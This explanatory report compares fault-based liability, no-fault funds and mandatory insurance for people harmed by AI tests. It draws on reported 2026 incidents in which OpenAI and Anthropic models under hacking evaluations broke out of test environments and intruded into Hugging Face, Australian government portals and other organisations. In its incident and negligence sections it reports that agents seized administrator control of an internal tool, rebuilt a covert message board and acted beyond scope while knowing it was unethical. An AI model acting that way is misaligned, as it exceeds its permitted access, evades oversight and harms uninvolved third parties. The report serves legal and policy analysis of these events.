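# Compensating people harmed by AI tests: fault-based liability, no-fault funds and mandatory insurance

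## Who gets hurt when AI is tested, and the main ways to pay them

Some tests of AI systems can harm people outside the company running them. A driverless car being tested shares the road with pedestrians and cyclists. A model being tested for hacking skills may run on computers that turn out to have internet access. When a test harms a third party, meaning a person or organisation that took no part in it, the loss can stay with the victim, or the law can shift it to the tester (the company or body that runs the test and controls its conditions), an insurer or a common fund. The law can shift the loss in three main ways. It can make the tester liable only if the tester is proved careless, set up a fund that pays without such proof, or make the tester liable regardless of care and require it to buy insurance before the test begins.

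In 2026 two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that models being tested had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The nearest thing to direct evidence about harm from tests inside laboratories is what those organisations asked for and what they got.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-July its staff found an intruder in the systems behind its live service. By 16 July, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had established that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys its services use. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.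 It could tell that AI agents had carried out the break-in, but it didn't know whose agents they were.

The agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July that it had been measuring its models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and that the models had searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their test. In a technical report in August, OpenAI dated the intrusion to 11–13 July and said the models had also taken four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July, and told Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face therefore knew of the harm several days before OpenAI did. The models had also got into four accounts at four other online services.

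Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to publish the agents' full activity records for researchers to study, and to commit $100 million of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). Delangue was not suing, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), and he did not tie the sum to his company's losses. He was asking for a public good, which no ordinary compensation rule would award.

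OpenAI did provide help with the forensic work and a place in its programme that gives security teams wider access to its models. It also worked with investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their findings, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The two publications partly meet the first request, but Delangue had asked for the records themselves, not accounts of them. The two companies do not appear to have announced a settlement by early December.

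Three infrastructure experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had cost $4 million to $15 million by early August, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), which added that OpenAI may simply have diverted computing power from its research budget. By early October, the wider review was costing more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the $100 million that Delangue wanted would pay for about 200 days of the review.

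OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, the earliest in April. In one case, the models took an organisation's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model's harmful code ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company, and the model took that company's credentials and went further into its systems. In the third, a model broke into a company's web application.

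Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had found all three cases by the next day, and sent notice to the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic offered them help with repairs but did not mention payment. Smalley and Greig (2026) noted in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Anthropic had still not named the victims in late September, so outsiders cannot ask them what they wanted.

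In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It also described one of the original three as more serious than it had first reported, saying the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A victim who settled in July based on the tester's first description might well have settled for too little.

The longest delay that OpenAI has had to explain came in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The timeline that follows comes from emails that a minister tabled in parliament in November, which Information Age used for *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September,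 83 days after the breach, OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

OpenAI's own review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. If that is right, the loss was the confidentiality of some unpublished statistics and internal agency files, plus the staff time spent checking and repairing the portal. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), the agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites in all, including those of a crime statistics bureau and a state health department.

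Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He pledged that OpenAI would notify affected parties at once and keep them informed, search its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and monitor the training of new models more closely (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A week earlier, the company had promised to set up an Australian task force to prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, 2026, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*). None of these commitments reimburses the agencies that had to clean up after the last incident.

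By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, so the named victims are a small part of the total. Victims are known to have received only what the testers chose to give, such as notice, apologies and technical help, although there has been one lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of the facts about their losses also come from the testers, except in the case of Hugging Face, which published its own account before it knew who was responsible.

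### Supervised trials, public trials and internal evaluations

An experimental deployment means running an AI system where it can affect real people or systems while its behaviour is still being tested. This can happen in three settings, and a victim's chances of being compensated depend a good deal on the setting.

In a supervised trial, someone independent of the tester has agreed to a plan beforehand and knows what is running, where and for how long. One example is a regulatory sandbox, which lets firms try out a product, sometimes with some rules or penalties relaxed. Another is a hospital trial of a diagnostic system overseen by an ethics committee. The supervisor can make insurance or a compensation plan a condition of entry. Patients who enrol in the hospital trial are participants and can read the terms before they sign. A third party might be a patient further down the queue who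 was treated late because the system ranked her case as minor.

A public trial puts an AI system among people who never agreed to take part. The standard example is a driverless car on an ordinary road. A pedestrian hit by the car knows what injured her and can usually find out who was running it. Courts and insurers also have long experience of deciding how much compensation an injury warrants.

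An internal evaluation that reaches outsiders is an unintended experimental deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic both intended their hacking tests to stay inside sealed environments. A tester who doesn't expect to affect third parties has little reason to insure against harming them, and no regulator has a process ready for such cases. The victim may be on another continent, have no connection to the tester and not know that anything has happened. The loss tends to consist of copied data, exposed credentials and weeks of staff time, which are harder to value than an injury such as a broken leg.

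### Four rules and one broken wrist

Suppose a company tests a delivery robot on a city pavement, and the robot runs into a woman and breaks her wrist. The injury costs her $30,000 in medical bills and lost wages.

Under **fault-based liability**, she gets the money only if she shows that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. For example, if the company skipped a brake check that a careful operator would have made, and working brakes would have stopped the robot in time, it owes her $30,000. If it did everything a careful operator would do, she bears the whole loss. With a new technology, much of the argument will be over what a careful operator does, and sometimes over who the operator was. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the test environments, about whether those environments had internet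 access. A victim who wanted to prove carelessness would have to work out which of the two should have checked. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that statement does not commit it to paying anyone.

Under **strict liability**, the brake check is irrelevant. The company owes the woman $30,000 because its robot caused the injury, however careful the company was. But she can't collect if the company has no money. A small start-up may be judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, and so has less reason to avoid causing it.

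With a **no-fault fund**, she claims from a pool of money instead of from the company. She has to prove her injury and its cause, but nobody decides whether the company was careless. The fund sets her payment by its own rules, and she might get $20,000 because those rules exclude part of her lost wages. The money can come from taxpayers or from a levy on testers. The company's share of the cost depends on the levy and on whether the fund has recourse, which is the right to recover what it has paid from whoever was responsible.

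**Compulsory insurance**, here called mandatory trial insurance, is meant to ensure that the company can pay for harm it is liable for. The company must hold cover for harm to others before it puts its robot on the pavement, and the insurer then pays whatever the company owes, up to the policy limit. What the company owes still depends on the liability rule. If that rule requires fault, the woman gets nothing when the company was careful, even if it was insured. The model compared here therefore combines insurance with strict liability, so she collects her $30,000 from the insurer without having to prove carelessness. One drawback of insurance is moral hazard, meaning that the company may take less care because someone else will bear the loss. Insurers can counter this with risk rating, which bases the premium on the company's own precautions or past losses instead of charging every company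 the same.

If the robot's log instead shows that it had stopped two metres away and that the woman slipped on wet leaves, she gets nothing under any of the four rules. No-fault rules still require proof that the robot caused the injury, which people miss when they take "no-fault" to mean "automatic".

In the incidents of 2026, the cause of the harm was often the hardest fact for a victim to obtain, whereas in an accident on a pavement it is usually plain. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and still could not say which model was behind them. Until OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had nobody to claim from and could not have proved to a fund for AI tests that the intruder was a test and not an ordinary criminal. Kwon agreed at the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The organisations that Anthropic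 reached had not known they had anything to claim for. A strict rule or a generous fund would not have helped these victims until the tester searched its own records and told them.

Victims can also contribute to the harm. Hugging Face had to close weaknesses in its own systems after the break-in, and Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. Whoever applies a rule that ignores the tester's fault may still have to decide how much to deduct for the victim's fault, and must also decide which consequences to compensate. Hugging Face advised its users, as a precaution, to replace their access tokens. None of the compensation models settles whether the test caused those hours of work for users whose data nobody touched.

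### Deterrence, payment and information

The first criterion for judging each compensation model is deterrence, meaning how the expected payments affect the care a tester takes and whether it runs the test at all. OpenAI's technical report describes a relevant decision. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, after an outage that the agents had caused, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began four days later. A compensation rule deters if the prospect of paying changes choices like these beyond what other pressures already do. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in August one of its engineers said that it was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", although no compensation rule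 had forced it to.

The payment criterion covers which victims get money, how much of their loss is compensated, how long they wait, and how much goes to lawyers and administrators. Hugging Face could reconstruct an intrusion in hours with its own staff and AI tools, but a dental practice could not. A compensation model that works only for victims like Hugging Face would do badly on this criterion.

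The last criterion is whether a compensation model brings out incident information, meaning records of a harmful or nearly harmful test that are detailed enough for others to learn from. Delangue sought this information when requesting the agents' full records. Disclosure does not always benefit victims, and Anthropic released the transcript of one incident but withheld the others to protect the organisations concerned. Testers also have their own reasons to delay disclosure, whatever reporting duties the law may come to impose. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted more of the facts before speaking to anyone. Testers that expect to pay compensation for whatever they admit have a further reason to delay.

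## What current law gives people harmed by an AI test

Under European Union rules, testers remain liable for harm caused by their AI tests, but the rules don't give victims a right to compensation, which must come from another law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives this right to injured individuals but not to companies, and it may not apply to a product still being tested. Victims the directive doesn't cover depend on national law, which often requires proof of fault.

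### The AI Act leaves compensation to other laws

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, deals with safety, not compensation. It sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that filter job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, and regulators can fine companies that break them. Article 57 requires each member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The regulator can suspend a sandbox test if it poses a serious risk that nobody can control.

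Companies in a sandbox "shall remain liable under applicable Union and national liability law" for damage to third parties, under the current text of the AI Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The participants in a sandbox are the companies, so "third parties" presumably includes people who agreed to be test subjects as well as bystanders. But regulators cannot fine a company for breaking the Act if it keeps to the agreed test plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same applies to fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. Martin Ebner, a lawyer quoted in Hodge (2026), *AI and regulatory sandboxes*, warned companies that this protection "is not immunity from civil liability".

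Victims lose no money when a regulator waives a fine, because fines go to public budgets, but they may find it harder to prove fault. In a fault-based claim, a broken rule is often the easiest evidence of carelessness. Tran, in *Who Foots the Bill* (2025), argues that when a sandbox relaxes the rules, a victim will struggle to show that a firm which kept to the relaxed version was at fault. This worry applies less to the EU's sandboxes, which cannot relax legal rules, as Ahern notes in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025). Even so, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems bind a company only once it markets the system or puts it into service, so a test victim will rarely have a breach of them to cite, whether or not the test took place in a sandbox. The company can also point out that a regulator approved its plan, and under Article 57 courts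 decide how much that should count.

A company can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox if it meets the conditions in Article 60. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* sets out the article with its official explanation. The company must submit a test plan to the national regulator for approval. If the regulator doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules that out. The test may last up to six months, plus another six if the company explains why it needs them. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

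The people being tested must also give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time. Law enforcement is an exception, where asking for consent might make the test impossible. In that case the test must not harm the people involved in any way, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*, Article 61 lists what everyone else must learn before agreeing, including the test's purpose and length, how to have a decision reversed and whom to contact. The list does not mention compensation or insurance. The duty to seek consent does not cover bystanders, since the Act defines a test's "subjects" as people who participate in it.

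Article 60(9) of the EU AI Act makes the tester liable, under applicable EU and national law, for "any damage caused in the course of their testing". A victim still has to prove fault if the applicable law requires it, even though the quoted wording looks like strict liability.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended these rules in July 2026, widening Article 60 to cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow road tests of driverless cars and similar trials of aircraft, trains and machinery. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, those trials must meet most of the conditions in Article 60, including the one on liability. They need not meet the condition that the system's outputs be reversible, so a trial can go ahead even though it could cause a collision, which cannot be reversed.

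The amendment also delayed several deadlines. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than planned, though some already have one. The requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 57, 60 and 61 have applied since August 2026. But until the high-risk requirements start, a company has less reason to test a system under Article 60, because it can market a system for assessing benefit claims without meeting the requirements that a test would help it prepare for.

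Laboratory tests like those behind the incidents of 2026 fall largely outside this scheme. Article 2(8), as reproduced by ETO, which tracks emerging technology, excludes testing before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing is done in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. A hacking test that escapes from a sealed environment doesn't fit that definition. Even if it did, the Act would again only refer the victim to "applicable" liability law.

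### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), is the nearest thing in European Union law to strict liability for AI. A victim must prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive treats software as a product. DataGuidance, a service that tracks regulation, points out that the preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

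The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the victim shows it is likely.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform* (2026). Older products remain under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. The new rules will therefore not help anyone harmed by the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this year.

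Whether the EU's product liability rules will help the victims of later tests depends on whether a system still under test counts as placed on the market or put into service. A company places a product on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. It puts a product into service when it first uses it in the EU in the course of business without having marketed it before. Neither definition requires the product to be finished. Under the AI Act, a properly run real-world test does not count as either, but only "within the meaning of this Regulation", so a tester cannot simply carry that exemption over to product liability. The directive also requires a manufacturer that uses this defence to prove that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

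The EU Court of Justice's 2001 ruling in *Veedfald*, on the 1985 directive, suggests how courts might approach the question. A Danish hospital had prepared a donated kidney for transplant by flushing it with a fluid made in a hospital laboratory, but the fluid was defective and ruined the kidney. The hospital's owner argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation, the equivalent test at the time, because the fluid had never left its control. The court disagreed because the hospital had used the fluid in treating a patient. But it added that the directive didn't cover products used against the producer's intention, for example before they were finished.

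By that reasoning, a company that deliberately sends a prototype car onto a public road has probably put it into service, while a company whose model breaks out of a sealed test has not. The car company could still argue that a trial is part of making the car, not using it. No court has ruled on the new definition, so an injured person cannot be sure that the directive applies.

If it does apply, the directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and the medical bills and lost wages that result from an injury. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work. It does not cover financial loss that does not result from injury or damage, or discrimination and breaches of privacy on their own. Victims can still claim for those under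 other laws.

A company cannot claim for its own losses under the directive, which compensates only "damage caused to natural persons" (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). It can sue only if it has taken over an individual's claim, as an insurer does after paying an injured customer. The usual justification is that businesses can protect themselves through contracts and insurance. That makes sense for a factory that buys a faulty machine, since it can negotiate a warranty with the seller, but less sense for a company harmed by somebody else's AI test, since it had no chance to negotiate a contract with the tester.

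An injured individual's claim can also fail because of what is often called the development risk defence. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the manufacturer cannot rely on its own ignorance. The defence must cover the whole period from when the manufacturer marketed the product or put it into service until the product leaves its control.

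This defence fits experiments well, because people run tests partly to find defects they don't know about. Suppose a delivery robot fails to see pedestrians under one rare type of street lamp, and no method available to any researcher would have revealed this. The first pedestrian it hits may get nothing. Once that accident has exposed the fault, the company can no longer call it undiscoverable, and since it still controls the robot, it should have to pay the next victim.

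The result can also depend on the country, because member states may keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence and may introduce new ones for particular types of product if they can justify them. Finland and Luxembourg rejected the defence altogether under the 1985 directive. A government that wanted to protect test victims could try to remove the defence for experimental AI without waiting for a new EU law.

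### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out. It would have kept the requirement to prove fault but made the proof easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Once a victim had proved fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault had caused the AI's behaviour. Companies could have used these rules too, for any type of loss that national law already recognised. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

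The incidents of 2026 revived the subject. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI*, that several members of the European Parliament believe the incidents exposed gaps in the law. They include Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss. In their view, neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents.

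The two sides are partly talking about different things, prevention and compensation. The AI Act gives the Commission ways to make testers more careful. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August, and by October it was looking into the reported incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. But victims would receive nothing from any fine it imposed, so the members of parliament are right that there is a gap in compensation.

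Reviving the 2022 proposal unchanged would not close this gap. It would have let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems, and the AI Act's list of those does not include a general model undergoing a hacking test. For other systems, courts could have presumed a causal link only if they found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The victim would still have needed to know whom to sue and to show that somebody was at fault.

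### Sandbox terms elsewhere and the case for suspending liability

Other sandboxes also leave the bill with the company, or fail to settle who pays. The table draws on Tran's comparison of their terms.

| Sandbox | Who pays for harm | Does the state accept liability? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah AI Learning Lab | The company, which cannot escape consumer protection law by blaming the AI | No, the terms expressly rule it out |
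| UK Financial Conduct Authority | The company, which must offer consumers redress where required | Terms silent |
| Saudi Arabia, emerging technology | The company, for damage to its customers | Terms silent |
| Brazil, AI | Unclear, though the scheme calls for some way to compensate consumers | Terms silent |

None of the four requires the state to pay for harm caused by a test it has approved. The EU's Article 57 doesn't address this either. The lack of a rule gives victims little room to sue the state, at least in Britain, where a separate statute protects the Financial Conduct Authority from claims for damages unless it acted in bad faith. Utah's bar on blaming the AI resembles California's AB 316, but neither makes a company pay if it took reasonable care.

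The terms also focus on consumers and customers. That suits finance, where a failed trial mostly hurts the people who signed up for the product. But a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot is not the tester's customer and would have to rely on ordinary accident law. Article 57 does at least mention third parties.

Jon Truby of Qatar University and several co-authors argue that developers should not be liable while an AI system is being tested. Under their proposal, summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, regulators would control the risk during sandbox tests, and strict liability would begin only after the system had passed them. They point out that some AI systems are so opaque that a developer can't find out how they will behave without trying them. They argue that strict liability during testing would therefore amount to a ban on developing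 such systems.

Truby and his co-authors support this by citing the sandbox run by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, where participants reported high satisfaction. But the participants are companies, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how outsiders would fare. Truby and his co-authors concede that their proposal is based on experience from financial technology and may need more research before it can apply to AI generally.

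The main objection to suspending liability during a test is that victims go unpaid. Tran makes this point about sandboxes that relax the rules, where promises of better regulation later "offer little recourse for those harmed during the interim experimental phase". The objection is stronger for a sandbox that suspends liability altogether. A pedestrian hit by a prototype car in its first week of testing would get nothing, while one hit by the same model after it had passed would be paid in full, even though the first pedestrian faced the greater danger and helped to make the car safer for the second.

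If supervision makes harm rare, liability should cost developers little on average, so they have less need of the exemption Truby proposes. If harm is common despite supervision, the exemption makes strangers pay much of the cost of development. A small developer may still reasonably fear a single ruinous claim, but insurance or a fund could address that fear while still compensating the victim. In Article 57(12), the EU decided against Truby's approach and kept sandbox participants liable from the start.

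### A pedestrian, a company and a benefit claimant

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car being tested in Germany can claim from the car's insurer, as she would after any other road accident. German law makes the keeper of a vehicle liable without proof of fault, and EU law requires vehicles to be insured. She probably won't need the AI Act or the Product Liability Directive. France also compensates injured pedestrians without proof of fault.

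Her position is weaker if a delivery robot hits her in a country whose strict liability rules for traffic accidents don't cover the robot. She can then claim under the Product Liability Directive. The directive covers injuries like hers, and she has a good argument that the company had put the robot into service, because it meant the robot to be on the pavement. She would still have to prove that the robot was defective, and the company might reply that nobody could have discovered the defect. If she loses on either point, she has to prove that the company was careless.

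A company whose data an escaped AI model has copied has a much harder time. It cannot use the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover data used professionally or data that was copied but not destroyed or corrupted. National law may require more than proof of fault. French law allows claims for most kinds of loss caused by fault, but German law generally protects a list of interests, such as health and property, that may not include a purely financial loss such as $200,000 spent on investigators and new credentials. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but only if the conduct was intentional or knowing, and a tester whose model broke out of a sealed environment will argue that it did not intend the hacking.

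The company may even have to pay compensation itself. If the stolen files describe its customers, those customers can claim under EU data protection law for financial loss or distress, provided that somebody broke that law. The obvious defendant is the company, because it held their data. It can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible, but that is hard if the model got in through a weakness the company should have fixed.

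Suppose an agency tests an AI system on people who have agreed to take part, and the system wrongly refuses a woman €900 a month in housing support. Article 60 gives her a way to have the decision reversed. If that takes four months, she should receive the missing €3,600. But by then she may have borrowed at high interest or lost her flat, and Article 60 has no rule for compensating such losses. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover them either, because they are purely financial. She would have to sue the agency or the developer under national law, usually by proving fault, or under equality law if the system had discriminated against her.

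She would have a better case if the agency had tested the system on her without her consent. The conditions in Article 60 apply during the test, so testing without consent would break the law, and she could use that breach as evidence of fault. An agency that skips the trial and starts using the system avoids those conditions. Under the amended timetable, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems in use before December 2027 into line with the Act.

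## The case for liability based on fault

Defenders of fault-based liability hold that a tester should pay for harm only when it has done something wrong. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, made the classic argument for this view in *The Common Law* (1881), where he wrote that an accidental loss should stay where it falls unless the person who caused it could have foreseen and avoided it. He reasoned that society gains from useful activity, so the law should not charge people for harm that no sensible person would have prevented. In his view, a lawsuit that moves a loss from one blameless party to another only adds to the cost, and anyone who wants protection from bad luck can buy insurance.

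This argument works best when people impose similar risks on each other, as two drivers do. The risks of an AI test are more one-sided. A company that tests a delivery robot hopes to profit from what it learns, while a pedestrian gets little from the test and would have to insure herself against injury.

Defenders also value courts' ability to raise the standard of care as knowledge grows, without waiting for a legislature. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. English judges applied the same flexible standard in a hospital's favour in 1954. Anaesthetic contaminated through invisible cracks in its glass containers had paralysed two men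 in 1947. The hospital owed them nothing because nobody had known of the danger at the time, but a hospital that repeated the mistake after the discovery would have been negligent. This standard leaves the first victims of an unknown danger without compensation, as does the development risk defence in EU product law.

Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues for negligence in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024) because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems, whereas product liability and much AI regulation concentrate on the technology. That focus suits AI tests, where the important question is often whether somebody should have stopped the run. Existing courts can also hear negligence claims, so no new agency is needed.

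### The Trump administration's preference for existing law

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, favor liability for a different reason. They argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Both support making developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. They prefer courts to regulators, but not necessarily fault-based liability, because existing US law includes some strict liability for defective products. President Trump, who has also rejected new safeguards, said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. Such enforcement may punish a company without compensating its victims.

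On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to remedy "any and all harm". Taken literally, that goes further than negligence law, since even a careful company would have to remedy the harm it caused. But the task force didn't say what would happen to companies that disobeyed, and its statement gives victims no right to sue.

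Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do. Few precedents establish who pays for the damage a rogue agent causes or how careful a developer has to be. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it was unsettled whether AI companies have any legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm. Courts can settle these questions, but only after someone has been harmed and has the money and evidence to sue.

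### A negligence claim, step by step

Suppose a California company is testing an AI model's hacking ability when the model gets onto the internet and breaks into a dental practice's computers. It copies patient files and deletes the appointment book. The practice closes for two days, pays investigators and estimates its loss at $60,000. To recover that money in a negligence claim, the practice must prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

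Duty means that the law required the testing company to take care not to harm the practice in this way. A pedestrian hit by a robot could show this with little difficulty, because California makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. Duty is harder for the dental practice to show because most of its loss is financial. When a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, local businesses sued the operator for the trade they lost as residents moved out. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that they could not recover purely financial losses through negligence. The testing company would cite that ruling, and the practice would reply that the model had damaged its property by deleting records. To support this, the practice would want a forensic report listing the deletions. The property damage argument would be weaker for an organisation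 whose files the model had only copied.

To prove breach, the practice must show that the company took less care than a reasonable tester would have. It needs to find out what the company's staff knew, which precautions they considered and what those would have cost. The company holds most of this evidence, in its network settings, alert logs, staff messages and the document approving the test.

The dispute over the Hugging Face intrusion illustrates such evidence. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group that has sued OpenAI, assembled a timeline largely from OpenAI's and METR's published reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that agents had found a way to the internet through an internal software tool by 26 May, and seized administrator control of the tool on 26 June. OpenAI took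 the tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents soon rebuilt their covert message board. A claimant would argue that, before resuming, a careful tester would have found out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI could answer that its staff looked into an alert in June and saw no need to stop the run.

OpenAI might also point to its competitors. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). In a negligence case, common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but the tugboat ruling shows why it may not be enough.

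To prove causation, the practice must show that the company's model was the intruder and that better precautions would have kept it out. It would have to match its own logs, if it kept any, with the tester's. If it learned of the intrusion months later, it would depend heavily on old records. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything relating to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). A dental practice cannot count on anyone making such a demand on its behalf. It would also need an expert to testify that, for example, a working alarm would have stopped the model in time.

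The harm must also have been foreseeable. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could exploit, without proper oversight. After the incidents of 2026, any developer would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen a model breaking out of a hacking test.

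Proving the loss is the easiest step for the dental practice, which has invoices from the investigators and a list of cancelled appointments. The risk that somebody will misuse the copied files is harder to value. If the practice had left a weak password in place and the court held it 25% responsible, its compensation would fall from $60,000 to $45,000.

### When a regulator has approved the test

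Critics of fault-based liability say many people harmed by tests will be unable to prove breach or causation. On breach, Tran objects that a company in a sandbox can point to the relaxed rules it followed.

A defender of fault-based liability can reply that obeying regulations and taking reasonable care are separate duties. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, but a jury may still find that the company should have done more. Relaxing a licensing requirement for delivery robots doesn't make it reasonable to run one with faulty brakes. The agreed test plan may also help the victim. If it limits the robot to walking pace and the robot was going twice as fast, she can show that the company clearly departed from a written standard.

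The injured person gets less help when the company followed a bad plan, because she then has to persuade a court that a reasonable company would have been more cautious than the regulator asked. A government could make this easier by stating in the sandbox terms that approval does not affect what the company owes outsiders, but she would still have to find an expert who could explain what was wrong with the plan.

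### When nobody can explain the system

Another objection is that nobody may be able to explain why an AI system did what it did. If the developer can't say why its robot failed to detect a pedestrian, the injured pedestrian can hardly prove that more careful training would have prevented the accident.

A victim often won't need to understand the model's internal workings, because negligence concerns the tester's decisions. If a model escapes, she can ask why the test environment had a route to the internet and why nobody noticed the model using it. Some agents also leave a readable record of their reasoning. METR's investigation, as LASST cites it, found agents that described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their reasoning. Opacity is a greater obstacle when the alleged carelessness was in the system's design or training, as it may be with the robot.

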